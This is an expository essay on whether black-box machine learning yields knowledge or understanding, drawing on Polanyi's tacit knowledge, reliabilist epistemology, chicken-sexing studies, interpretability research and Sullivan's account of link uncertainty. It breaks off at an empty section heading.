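# Whether black-box machine learning yields understanding, and whether trust in it should rest on explanations or on tests

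## Black boxes, tacit skills and the two questions in dispute

In machine learning, a computer picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are neural networks, mathematical functions that can contain billions of adjustable numbers. Trained networks recognise faces and mark tumours on scans. Their builders can inspect every number and still be unable to follow how the network turns a particular scan into a verdict. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether the success of black boxes counts as knowledge or gives people understanding, and about what would justify trusting these systems.

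### Training and testing an image classifier

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure for building a neural network, such as one that sorts photographs of animals. Researchers collect pictures and label each one with the animal's name. They then choose an architecture, which is an arrangement of simple units ("neurons") in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function that works roughly as a threshold. The researchers set the number of neurons and layers, while the weights are set by training.

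At the start the weights are arbitrary and the outputs are worthless. Suppose the network takes in a cat picture, for which the correct output is 1, and gives 0.3. A loss function converts the miss into a single figure. With the squared loss, a common choice, that figure is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The training algorithm, gradient descent, then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

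new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

After one such correction, the output for that picture might be 0.35 and the loss 0.42. The algorithm repeats this many times across the whole collection to reduce the average loss, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like.

A low loss on the training pictures proves little by itself, because a large enough network can in effect memorise them. Researchers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure the network's performance on those, which is called a held-out test. They accept the network for use if it does well, and otherwise change the architecture or the settings and train again. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that researchers typically make the two sets by splitting one collection at random. A good score is thus evidence about further pictures of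 the same kind, but much weaker evidence about pictures of a different kind. The network may still rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in that collection but not in general.

### Why having every weight is not enough

A toy case shows the difficulty. A trained network classifies pictures of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, using two neurons that feed a single output. Neuron A multiplies the four brightnesses by 1.0, −2.0, 0.6 and 1.0, and neuron B multiplies them by −0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and −1.0. Each neuron adds up its products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output is 1.5 times A's total minus 0.5 times B's, and anything above 0.5 counts as "cat". For a picture with brightnesses 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, A passes on 0.8 and B passes on 0.4, so the output is 1.0 and the network classifies the picture as "cat".

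Anyone can check that arithmetic in a minute, but whether brightness in the third pixel counts in favour of "cat" depends on the other three pixels. When both neurons are active, extra brightness there raises the output at a rate of 0.3 (0.9 through A, less 0.6 through B). If only A is active, the rate is 0.9. If only B is active, the extra brightness counts against "cat", at a rate of 0.6. None of the ten weights corresponds to an ear or a whisker. A colour photograph 200 pixels square contains 120,000 brightness values, and a working network sends them through many layers of this kind.

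The philosopher Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a neural network is fully transparent as mathematics, because every weight can be inspected and a computer can run the whole calculation. But people lack a translation of that calculation into the terms of the subject, such as cats or tumours, that would let them see how the parts contribute to the answer.

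### Polanyi and the skills nobody could write down

People have long been in a similar position with their own abilities. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is his term for what people can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words, and his standard example is recognising a face. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a person will usually fit millions of others, though an acquaintance could tell him apart from all of them at a glance. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same class, because textbooks list the symptoms but a student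 has to learn at the bedside what they look like.

Polanyi explained this by how attention works. Someone who recognises a face relies on its features while attending to the whole, and he held that nobody can rely on a feature and attend to it at the same time. A cyclist who concentrated on each muscle would fall off. Polanyi granted that later study may identify some of the features or movements involved, but his claim required only that the person had the skill before the study.

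The philosopher Tim Thornton thinks this goes too far. In *tacit knowledge* (2020), he objects that Polanyi's view requires recognition always to rest on further features the person does not know about, and that Polanyi gives no good reason to believe this. Recognising a colour may not rest on anything further. A man who picks out his own raincoat may be attending to exactly the sleeve and shoulder that distinguish it, but lack a tailor's vocabulary to describe them. Thornton keeps a narrower idea of tacit knowledge, as practical knowledge that people can convey by demonstration in a particular setting but not in words alone.

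The narrower idea is enough to explain why programmers struggled with such tasks for decades. A conventional program needs a rule written in advance. The rule "pointed ears and whiskers" wrongly includes foxes and misses a cat asleep with its face tucked away. The programmer has to add a clause for every exception. She can see at once that the animal is a cat, but she cannot say what would complete the list. Economists call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, and it largely limited automation to work that people could spell out.

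Learning from examples gets round the obstacle because people only have to give their judgements. Polanyi had remarked that a teacher who defines a word by pointing at instances leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by his own effort. A set of labelled pictures does the same with a very large number of instances, and gradient descent closes the gap. Both a person and a machine can then sort the pictures, though neither states the rule for doing so.

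### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it reaches its outputs, even with full access to its numbers. People also call algorithms opaque for other reasons, two of which the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A company or government may conceal how its system works, which disclosure would fix. Or the information may be public but its readers may lack the training to use it, in which case they need an expert. Neither disclosure nor an expert helps when even the people who built the system cannot follow it. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis Creel quotes, attributed this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between optimisation across very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

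Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on one machine, with one set of data. Having one of these does not guarantee the others, and each exposes different faults. For example, reading the code will not reveal that cosmic rays have flipped stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope. With a neural network, people know the training algorithm, and if the network is small enough they can trace every neuron's response to a new picture, but they do not know what rule the training produced or how much each neuron contributed to the output.

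Climate models can be opaque too. Creel describes some that modellers have extended and patched for years, with fixes that work for no principled reason, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model carries out. This opacity comes from the way people built the models, and a smaller program of the same type would be easier to follow. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in neural networks, however, may be irreducible. The course of training depends on the arbitrary starting weights and the particular training data, and each correction changes the conditions for the next. These features make it hard even for designers with full access to understand how the weights evolve, and removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn.

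### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Anyone who objects to an opaque model can use a different kind of model or try to explain the opaque one. In 2016 researchers used the word "interpretable" for both approaches, and Lipton wrote to distinguish them.

An interpretable model is one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Lipton distinguished several standards of interpretability. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's numbers. Decomposability requires that each input, number and step have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether mathematicians can prove that it will settle on a single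 solution. The four-pixel network above meets the standard of simulatability but not decomposability.

A model's type therefore does not determine whether people can understand it. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model (a weighted sum) with enough inputs, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Weights that look easy to interpret can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

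A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common form is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other methods retrieve similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these malignant ones") or generate a sentence of justification. These methods leave the black box unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, but their explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not describe what actually produced the output. Lipton cites a project that trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. The second model's sentences could be plausible and still have little to do with the first model's choices. Saliency maps are also limited because each applies to only one image, and changing a single pixel may produce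 a very different map.

Human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency either, and Lipton writes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Defenders of black boxes can argue from this that machines shouldn't be held to a standard nobody applies to doctors. It is equally a reason to be wary of plausible explanations, whether they come from people or machines. Lipton draws this second lesson himself, citing admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that often disguised discrimination.

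### Understanding a model and understanding its subject

Understanding something means grasping why it happens or how its parts depend on one another, not just knowing that it happens. In these debates, the thing to be understood may be the model or the part of the world it represents, and a person can understand either one without understanding the other.

Creel gives an example of a model that is easy to understand even though the phenomenon it predicts is not. In 1978 the economist Ray Fair published a model of American elections which predicts that a strong economy returns the party in power to office. A reader can see at once what drives the prediction, and the correlation is fairly robust. Political scientists still did not regard the model as a satisfying theory, because it did not explain how prosperity turns into votes.

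Duede describes the opposite case. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and their algebraic properties but could not say what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time on held-out knots, where chance would have given 25 per cent, so some relationship had to exist. By measuring how sensitive the network's error was to each input, they narrowed the list to three quantities and used these to form a conjecture. They used the network only to decide where to look, so its accuracy was not part of the mathematical justification, and nobody needed to know how it computed its answers. The example is favourable, since mathematicians can check a conjecture without relying on the network, and the sensitivity measurement was itself a modest post-hoc explanation.

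### The two questions

The first question is whether a black box's success amounts to knowledge or understanding, and whose. If a network classifies scans correctly far more often than not, and a doctor believes its result, does the doctor know that the patient has a tumour? Reliabilists, who hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, can say yes even though the doctor has no reasons to give beyond the track record. Philosophers who require reasons will hesitate, and they have the same difficulty with human tacit skill. Understanding requires more, because correctly detecting a tumour does not explain why it is there.

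The second question is what trust should rest on, and the answer depends heavily on what trust means. If it means only confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton argues, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. People may also want to know whether the model will hold up in conditions unlike the test, or which cases it gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err should not be expected to make results worse, whereas a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor, yet the two can have the same overall score. Appropriate trust, meaning reliance on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong, therefore requires more than knowing its average performance. DARPA, the American defence research agency, sought to build such trust through explanations. Others would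 rely on tested performance, or would use only interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Duede regards a score on held-out data as real evidence, an ordinary induction from past success to future success, but says that such evidence typically falls short of what most scientific disciplines accept as justification.

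## Whether a reliable skill that nobody can put into words is knowledge

### Ryle and Goldman on judgement without reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people can know how to do something without knowing any list of truths about how to do it. A witty person, for example, can make good jokes without having a recipe for them. Ryle's opponents held that intelligent action always begins with consulting a rule, which the person then applies. He replied that people can consult rules well or badly, since they may pick one that doesn't fit the case. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require a second rule, the second would require a third, and nobody would ever act. Ryle concluded that some abilities must work without a rule. He called them knowing how, as distinct from knowing that, which is knowledge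 of facts.

By this standard Polanyi's cyclist has knowledge, and so does anyone who can recognise a face. But recognition also produces beliefs. A doctor who is good at reading scans comes to believe that a patient has a tumour, and that belief may count as knowledge that something is so. On the traditional view, it counts only if she has reasons for it and can give them.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, dropped that requirement. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and other ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad often lead to error. Those they regard as good, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process caused it. The process may sometimes fail, and justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone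 who glimpses it far off. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. Goldman holds that people who have forgotten where they learned a fact can still be justified in believing it if the original evidence was good and their memory preserved the belief.

To count as knowledge, a belief that is justified in this sense must also be true, and by more than luck. In Goldman's best-known example of luck, Henry drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to point at the only real barn and calls it a barn. He is right, but he would also have called the fakes barns.

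### What chicken sexers can and cannot say

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the chicken sexer as a stock example in favour of views like Goldman's. Chicken sexers identify male chicks soon after hatching so that egg producers can remove them before spending money on feed. The sexer in the example can reliably tell males from females but does not know how. Many philosophers find it plausible that he knows a chick is male simply because he is so good at telling. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) quotes a professional whose colleague once told him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

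Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what such experts see. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to mark the critical area on 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The psychologists studied the circled areas and noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. When they drew the contrast for Carlson, he agreed it distinguished the sexes.

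Thirty-six students and staff at two universities, none of whom had any experience, then sorted the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Nobody told them how well they had done. Those at one university then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead, which described male beads as round like a ball and female ones as pointed or flat. Both groups sorted the same pictures again in a new order. The instructed group improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while the others fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent. The paper describes the two groups as halves of the 36 but reports results for 16 uninstructed people. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

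The novices had not become better than the professionals at the job itself. The pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and the professionals never misclassified the most common types. With live chicks, the professionals reported best accuracy rates above 99 per cent, at nearly 1,000 birds an hour. They can squeeze a bead they are unsure about and watch its shape change, which they cannot do with a photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar also limited their result to the visual part of the task, because opening the vent without harming the chick takes a manual skill that cannot be learned from an instruction sheet.

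The pattern of errors is better evidence about what the experts see. Before the instructions, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21, where 1 is a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups found largely the same pictures hard. This suggests that the professionals also respond to the shape of the bead. It doesn't prove it, because a misleading photograph can fool people who use different cues. One weakness of the design is that the instructed and uninstructed groups came from different universities. Another is that the researchers tested their rule only on the 18 pictures in which they had found it, so the 84 per cent is weak evidence about how the novices would do with new birds.

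Even with those reservations, the experiment undermines the idea that nobody could put the skill into words. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None recalled seeing a simple diagram in training, which had consisted of sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. The way sexers were trained may therefore partly explain why they said so little about the skill. As Polanyi had allowed, an outside observer can find words for much of a skill that is tacit for the person who has it.

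Horsey concludes more generally that expert recognition relies on separate cues even when it feels like taking in a whole. His main evidence comes from reading. Most people feel that they recognise words at a glance, yet when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, readers often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing. But Horsey extends this finding to chick sexing only by analogy, and the simple rule about the bead does not cover everything sexers learn. Sexers reached 95 per cent accuracy in a few months but needed years to master the rare types, some of which they seem to identify by their resemblance to earlier cases.

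Finding the cue makes no difference to whether Carlson had knowledge, because his judgements were just as accurate before anyone drew the sketch. A bigger problem for the example is that working sexers had excellent reasons to trust themselves. Employers kept careful records, and one hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked. A sexer who could not describe his method could still cite his score. Testing whether reliability is enough by itself requires a case in which the person has no such record.

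### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour invented such a case, and Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, sets out the series of examples that leads up to it. In the earlier ones, a clairvoyant ignores evidence against her belief or her power. Maud, for example, goes on trusting her clairvoyance although her friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. Goldman could deal with Maud's case because he had added the condition that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. For Maud, that process was considering her friends' evidence.

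BonJour imagines Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having the power. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour holds that this belief is unjustified, because Norman has no more reason to accept it than he would have to accept a hunch. If Norman also believed, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General was in Chicago, and had to bet on one of the two beliefs, BonJour says it would be rational to choose the one about Chicago, even though his clairvoyance never fails.

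Keith Lehrer's example uses an instrument instead of a strange power. Someone implants an accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head and connects it to his brain, so that he automatically forms true beliefs about the temperature. He knows nothing about the device. Lehrer asks whether he knows the temperature, and many people are inclined to say that he only has correct opinions about it.

Some reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp know, while others try to explain why they seem not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a later theory of Goldman's, in which people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list. This explains the reaction to Norman but doesn't show that the reaction is correct. On the same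 theory, people would refuse to credit an excellent new instrument until they had heard how well it performs.

Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliability. He holds that a belief that does not come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight does. A chick sexer's trained eye would probably qualify, but Truetemp's implant would not. In a third proposal, Goldman separated strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which requires only that the believer blamelessly follow methods her community trusts. Norman's belief is strongly justified but not weakly justified. If a doctor followed a badly flawed classifier that her whole profession trusted, her belief would be only weakly justified.

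None of these replies has settled the matter. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) judges several of them unsuccessful and looks for the fault in higher-order defeat, meaning something that undercuts a person's trust in the source of a belief. *The Subject's Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why it Fails* criticizes the example itself, because BonJour gives Norman's belief a particular psychological feature by asking readers to think of it as an unfounded hunch. Readers may be reacting to how the belief feels to Norman, whereas sexers say they see that a chick is male.

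Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, objected that BonJour's standard rules out too much. People can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, because of receptors in their muscles and joints that most have never heard of. They have not reflected on this source of belief, and nobody calls them irresponsible for relying on it. This is a good reason to doubt that every justified belief needs a reflective check. It does less to justify Norman's belief, because people have spent a lifetime finding their legs where they felt them to be, and Norman has had no comparable chance to find out whether his clairvoyance works.

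### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa's solution was to distinguish two grades of knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust blows it off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt when it hits because of the archer's skill. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt, which gives the believer a competent view of her own reliability.

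A chick sexer who has never learned how accurate he is could have animal knowledge that a chick is male. Once he knows his record, he can have reflective knowledge too, even if he still cannot describe what he looks for, because he can know how reliable he is without knowing how he does it. On Sosa's distinction, then, reliability is enough for the lower grade of knowledge, as reliabilists hold, while the higher grade must also meet BonJour's demand.

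BonJour would not count the lower grade as knowledge in Norman's case, so part of the disagreement remains. Truetemp raises another difficulty, because the competence that makes his beliefs true seems to belong to the thermometer and the people who built it. Someone who relies on a classifier is in the same position, so it matters who or what is supposed to have the knowledge.

### Whether the model itself could know

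In KMWorld's *AI's new type of knowledge*, the writer David Weinberger thinks that machine learning has produced a new type of knowledge, which often comes without explanations and which people may be able to check only by how well it performs. He would still call it knowledge because the world is too complex for simple laws to cover everything, and models succeed by handling that complexity.

Weinberger gives the other side in KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance*. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had told him that he did not know how he caught a ball either. Weinberger agreed that know-how can work without being transparent, and he said the same of knowledge that people put into sentences and build up together. For example, he remembers that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* in 1599 but has forgotten which book he learned it from. If the date mattered, though, somebody could trace the sources. There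 may be no way to check how a deep neural network reached its conclusion, so Weinberger also calls deep learning a radical advance in ignorance.

Checking by performance alone is older than Weinberger's description suggests. Hatcheries checked chick sexers that way for decades, and Goldman's theory already covers judgements whose basis nobody can state. With machine learning, the new difficulty is that people can inspect every number in a model and still cannot work out how it reached its answer, even when that matters.

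The main objection to calling the model a knower is that a classifier has no beliefs. Goldman's theory applies to processes that produce beliefs, and he hesitantly limited these to events inside the believer's nervous system. A scan classifier produces a number, such as 0.97 for "tumour". A belief normally connects with the believer's other beliefs and desires. A doctor who believes there is a tumour, for example, also expects symptoms and worries about the patient. The four-pixel network above multiplies and adds, and nothing in it has those connections. A larger classifier does more of the same arithmetic. The objection seems decisive for a program that only labels scans, but it is harder to apply to a system that converses and pursues tasks.

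In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) denies that the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief straightforwardly applies to CLERE, his name for a neural network learner. He grants it a thin kind of know-how, limited to performance in the area of its training. He does not call this tacit knowledge in Polanyi's full sense, because the network has no body and means nothing by its outputs. He adds that opacity alone does not make a skill tacit. On this view, people's inability to follow a network is a fact about them, so it is not evidence that the network has the sort of skill a diagnostician has.

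### What a test record gives the user

Even if the model has no beliefs, the doctor who reads its output does. Suppose two hospitals have identical copies of one network. The first hospital tries its copy on 1,000 held-out scans. The network flags 100 of them, and 90 of those turn out to show tumours. The second hospital does not test its copy and has not heard of the first hospital's results. A doctor in each hospital then sees the network flag a new scan and comes to believe, correctly, that the patient has a tumour.

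The two networks are equally reliable, and neither doctor can explain why her network flagged the scan. But the first doctor has a reason for her belief, because nine out of ten flagged scans in the test showed tumours, while the second has only the flag. The second doctor's position is much like Truetemp's, except that she knows the device is there and could ask about it.

The first doctor is like someone reading a tested thermometer, who may not know why the liquid rises but knows that past readings were accurate. BonJour accepts reasons of this kind. He says that an outside observer who knew Norman was reliable could use him as people use a thermometer. Norman lacks the observer's information about his reliability, which is the kind of information a test record supplies. So even a philosopher who demands reasons can allow that the first doctor knows.

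Goldman's theory also distinguishes between the two doctors if their beliefs are treated as results of inference. He requires that the reasoning usually lead from truths to truths and that the beliefs it starts from be justified themselves. The first doctor reasons from the flag and the network's success rate, and the test justifies her belief about that rate. If the second doctor infers the tumour from the flag alone, she resembles someone in another of Goldman's examples, who believes whatever the Pope asserts. Goldman says people would not regard those beliefs as justified even if the Pope were infallible. He tentatively suggests judging habits of thought more general than "believe this one source", and by that standard the untested network's accuracy would not be enough to justify the second doctor's belief.

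A thermometer still has an advantage over the classifier, because physicists know why it works and can say in advance where it will stop working. A mercury thermometer, for example, is useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. There may be no such theory for the classifier, so the doctor depends on the test having included cases like her patient's. Suppose 80 of the 100 flagged scans came from a new scanner, and the network was right about 78 of them. The other 20 came from an old scanner, and it was right about 12. For a patient on the old scanner, the relevant figure could be 90 per cent or 60 per cent, depending on whether one describes the process as flagging scans or as flagging scans from the old scanner.

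Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Goldman admitted that he could not say precisely how broadly to describe a process. Eyesight, for example, is generally reliable but not in the dark. The doctor should use the narrower figure if she has it, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate. If nobody recorded which scanner produced which scan, she will rely on the 90 per cent figure and have no way of telling that it is too high for this patient.

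### The institution behind the user

Few doctors see such figures themselves. A hospital committee may hold the results for both scanners, while the doctor on duty knows only that the committee approved the network. Thalmann concludes that competence belongs mainly to the whole practice that trains, validates and corrects a system, and that the model is an instrument within it. This fits how hospitals divide the work, with one group labelling the scans, another running the test and a third investigating mistakes. It also partly answers Weinberger's worry about *Hamlet*, because people can trace the claim that the network is reliable back to particular scans and the biopsies that settled the diagnoses, even though they cannot trace how the network produced its result.

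A hospital does not have beliefs in the ordinary sense either, so anyone who denies that a classifier can know needs to explain how an institution could. The easiest explanation is that "the hospital knows" is shorthand for what its staff collectively know, so somebody on the staff has to know the test results and understand which patients they cover. If that person leaves and nobody else reads the file, the network will be as accurate as before, but the doctors who still use it will have little more reason to trust it than Truetemp has to trust his implant.

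## Whether a model nobody can read can help people understand the world

### Answers that arrive before explanations

A doctor who relies on a well-tested classifier may know that her patient has a tumour without knowing why it grew. Scientists usually want to know why as well. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer that works before anyone can explain why it works. Doctors have long relied on such answers. Patients took aspirin for generations before pharmacologists found out how it relieves pain, a discovery that also explained why it can harm the stomach. Zittrain worries that machine learning produces unexplained answers much faster than researchers can explain them, and that people will use these answers to build further systems that fail in ways nobody can foresee.

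Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, imagines a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth but has never thought about the mechanism. The man knows why the Earth is warming, but he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Being able to answer such what-if questions is a common test of understanding, and a system that only makes forecasts may leave its users in the man's position. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, say that even an oracle with perfect predictions would not give physicists scientific insight, because they would still want to ask why.

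Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, largely accepts this description of learned models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that scientists can train systems to predict accurately and much faster than traditional models built from basic laws. But he says the trained systems are "not necessarily models that explain anything". He thinks science depends on finding good abstractions, which keep what is useful for prediction and drop the rest.

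One of his examples is the motion of the planets. Seen from Earth, some planets appear to go backwards for a while. People could predict these reversals centuries ago, but the rules were complicated. Once astronomers treated the Earth as one more planet going round the Sun, it became obvious that the reversals happen when a faster planet overtakes a slower one. Another example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It leaves out the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure. Anyone who knows the law can work out that doubling the absolute temperature in a sealed container doubles the pressure.

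LeCun is trying to build networks that learn their own abstractions and use them to make predictions. Success would not automatically help people understand the world, because a network's abstractions could be as hard to read as its weights. Wetzel and colleagues point out that the concepts a network learns are not guaranteed to match the ones scientists use, so someone will generally have to translate between them.

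### What Schelling's checkerboard needed

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan denies that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. She starts with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. On his checkerboard, two types of coin represent people of two races, and empty squares represent vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other type, so a coin with eight neighbours moves if six are of the other type but stays if five are. The coins end up in segregated blocks, even though the rule allows a coin to stay when it is in a minority.

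People can learn this from the model without knowing how a particular version of it works. Programmers may write it in different languages, or somebody may move the coins by hand. Nobody has to follow any particular coin across the board either. Sullivan concludes that people can gain understanding from a model without knowing much about its implementation, meaning the detailed steps by which it gets its result.

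Schelling's model at first lacked evidence about real towns. It showed how segregation could happen, but institutional racism might still have caused all actual segregation. Years later, empirical tests gave limited support to the idea that personal preferences were an actual cause. On Sullivan's account, only then could the model help people understand why real neighbourhoods are segregated. The tests had reduced what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real thing it is used to study. Researchers had not changed the rules for moving the coins or looked more closely at how the model ran.

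She does set a limit on how much ignorance is tolerable. If people knew only that mixed boards went in and segregated boards came out, they could not use the model to explain anything about housing. She argues that neural networks are less opaque than that, because their builders know how they trained them and can use saliency maps to find out roughly which parts of the input matter.

### Three networks with the same opacity

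Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built the first, called deep patient, from the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and several cancers, and reported a 15 per cent improvement in accuracy. One of the researchers admitted that the team did not know how the model worked.

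Deep patient did badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which the researchers had expected to be easy. They suspected that routine screening was the cause. If doctors test nearly everybody for a disease, having had the test is only weak evidence that a patient will develop it. This suggests that the model partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests. Such a decision may be an excellent sign that someone is ill, but it does not explain the illness. For Sullivan, deep patient shows that old records can help predict many diseases, and it suggests correlations for researchers to investigate, but it does not yet explain why anyone becomes ill.

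Her second network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. She therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention, at least for patients with white skin, whose moles appear in most of the training photographs.

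The third network, built by Wang and Kosinski, guesses sexual orientation from faces, using photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, the model could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the model picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The model's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence for the theory. Sullivan concludes that the three networks, which are equally opaque, differ in how much they help people understand because they differ in link uncertainty.

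### Räz and Beisbart's objection

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree with Sullivan in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*. They argue that whether she is right depends on what counts as understanding. If a modest grasp of the phenomenon is enough, she may be right, but then she has not claimed much. If understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon, they hold that a poor grasp of neural networks limits what people can understand by using them.

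The comparison of the three networks shows that outside evidence matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't, because all three are equally opaque. That would require comparing models that differ in opacity but are supported by the same evidence. Suppose a dermatologist could use either the melanoma network or a short checklist that gives points for features such as a ragged border or uneven colour, and that the same medical research supported both. With the checklist, she could say that a mole scored highly because of its border and work out how it would have scored with a smooth one. With the network, she would know that it had flagged the mole and that appearance is generally a good guide to cancer. She would be less able to explain this case, as Räz and Beisbart would predict.

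Opacity also makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Research showing that ragged borders indicate cancer helps explain the network's success only if the network responds to ragged borders. Sullivan partly allows for this by asking for saliency maps, and her criticism of the face classifier depends on knowing that it used grooming. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes another case. Researchers had trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A more readable model trained on the same data rated patients with asthma as very low risk. These patients had survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing, and did not put it into use. Sullivan rightly describes this as a failure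 of the link between model and patients, but the researchers discovered it by reading the other model.

Her argument is stronger against people who think that transparency alone would provide understanding. Researchers who could follow every calculation in the face classifier would learn how much a beard or a camera angle contributed, but nothing about the origins of sexual orientation. Fair's election model is entirely readable, yet it doesn't explain how prosperity turns into votes. Explaining something with a model seems to require evidence about the world and enough knowledge of the model to see which evidence applies to it. That is much less than following every weight, but it may be more than a saliency map provides.

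Sullivan herself also raises the worry that the explanation may come entirely from the outside evidence. She answers that a model can remain useful after that evidence has been gathered. This is convincing for Schelling's checkerboard, because it lets people watch mild preferences add up to segregation, which a survey of preferences would not have shown them. The melanoma network shows nothing comparable. Most of the understanding in that case seems to come from dermatology, although the network could still draw attention to a visual pattern that dermatologists had missed.

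### Simplified models that are not strictly true

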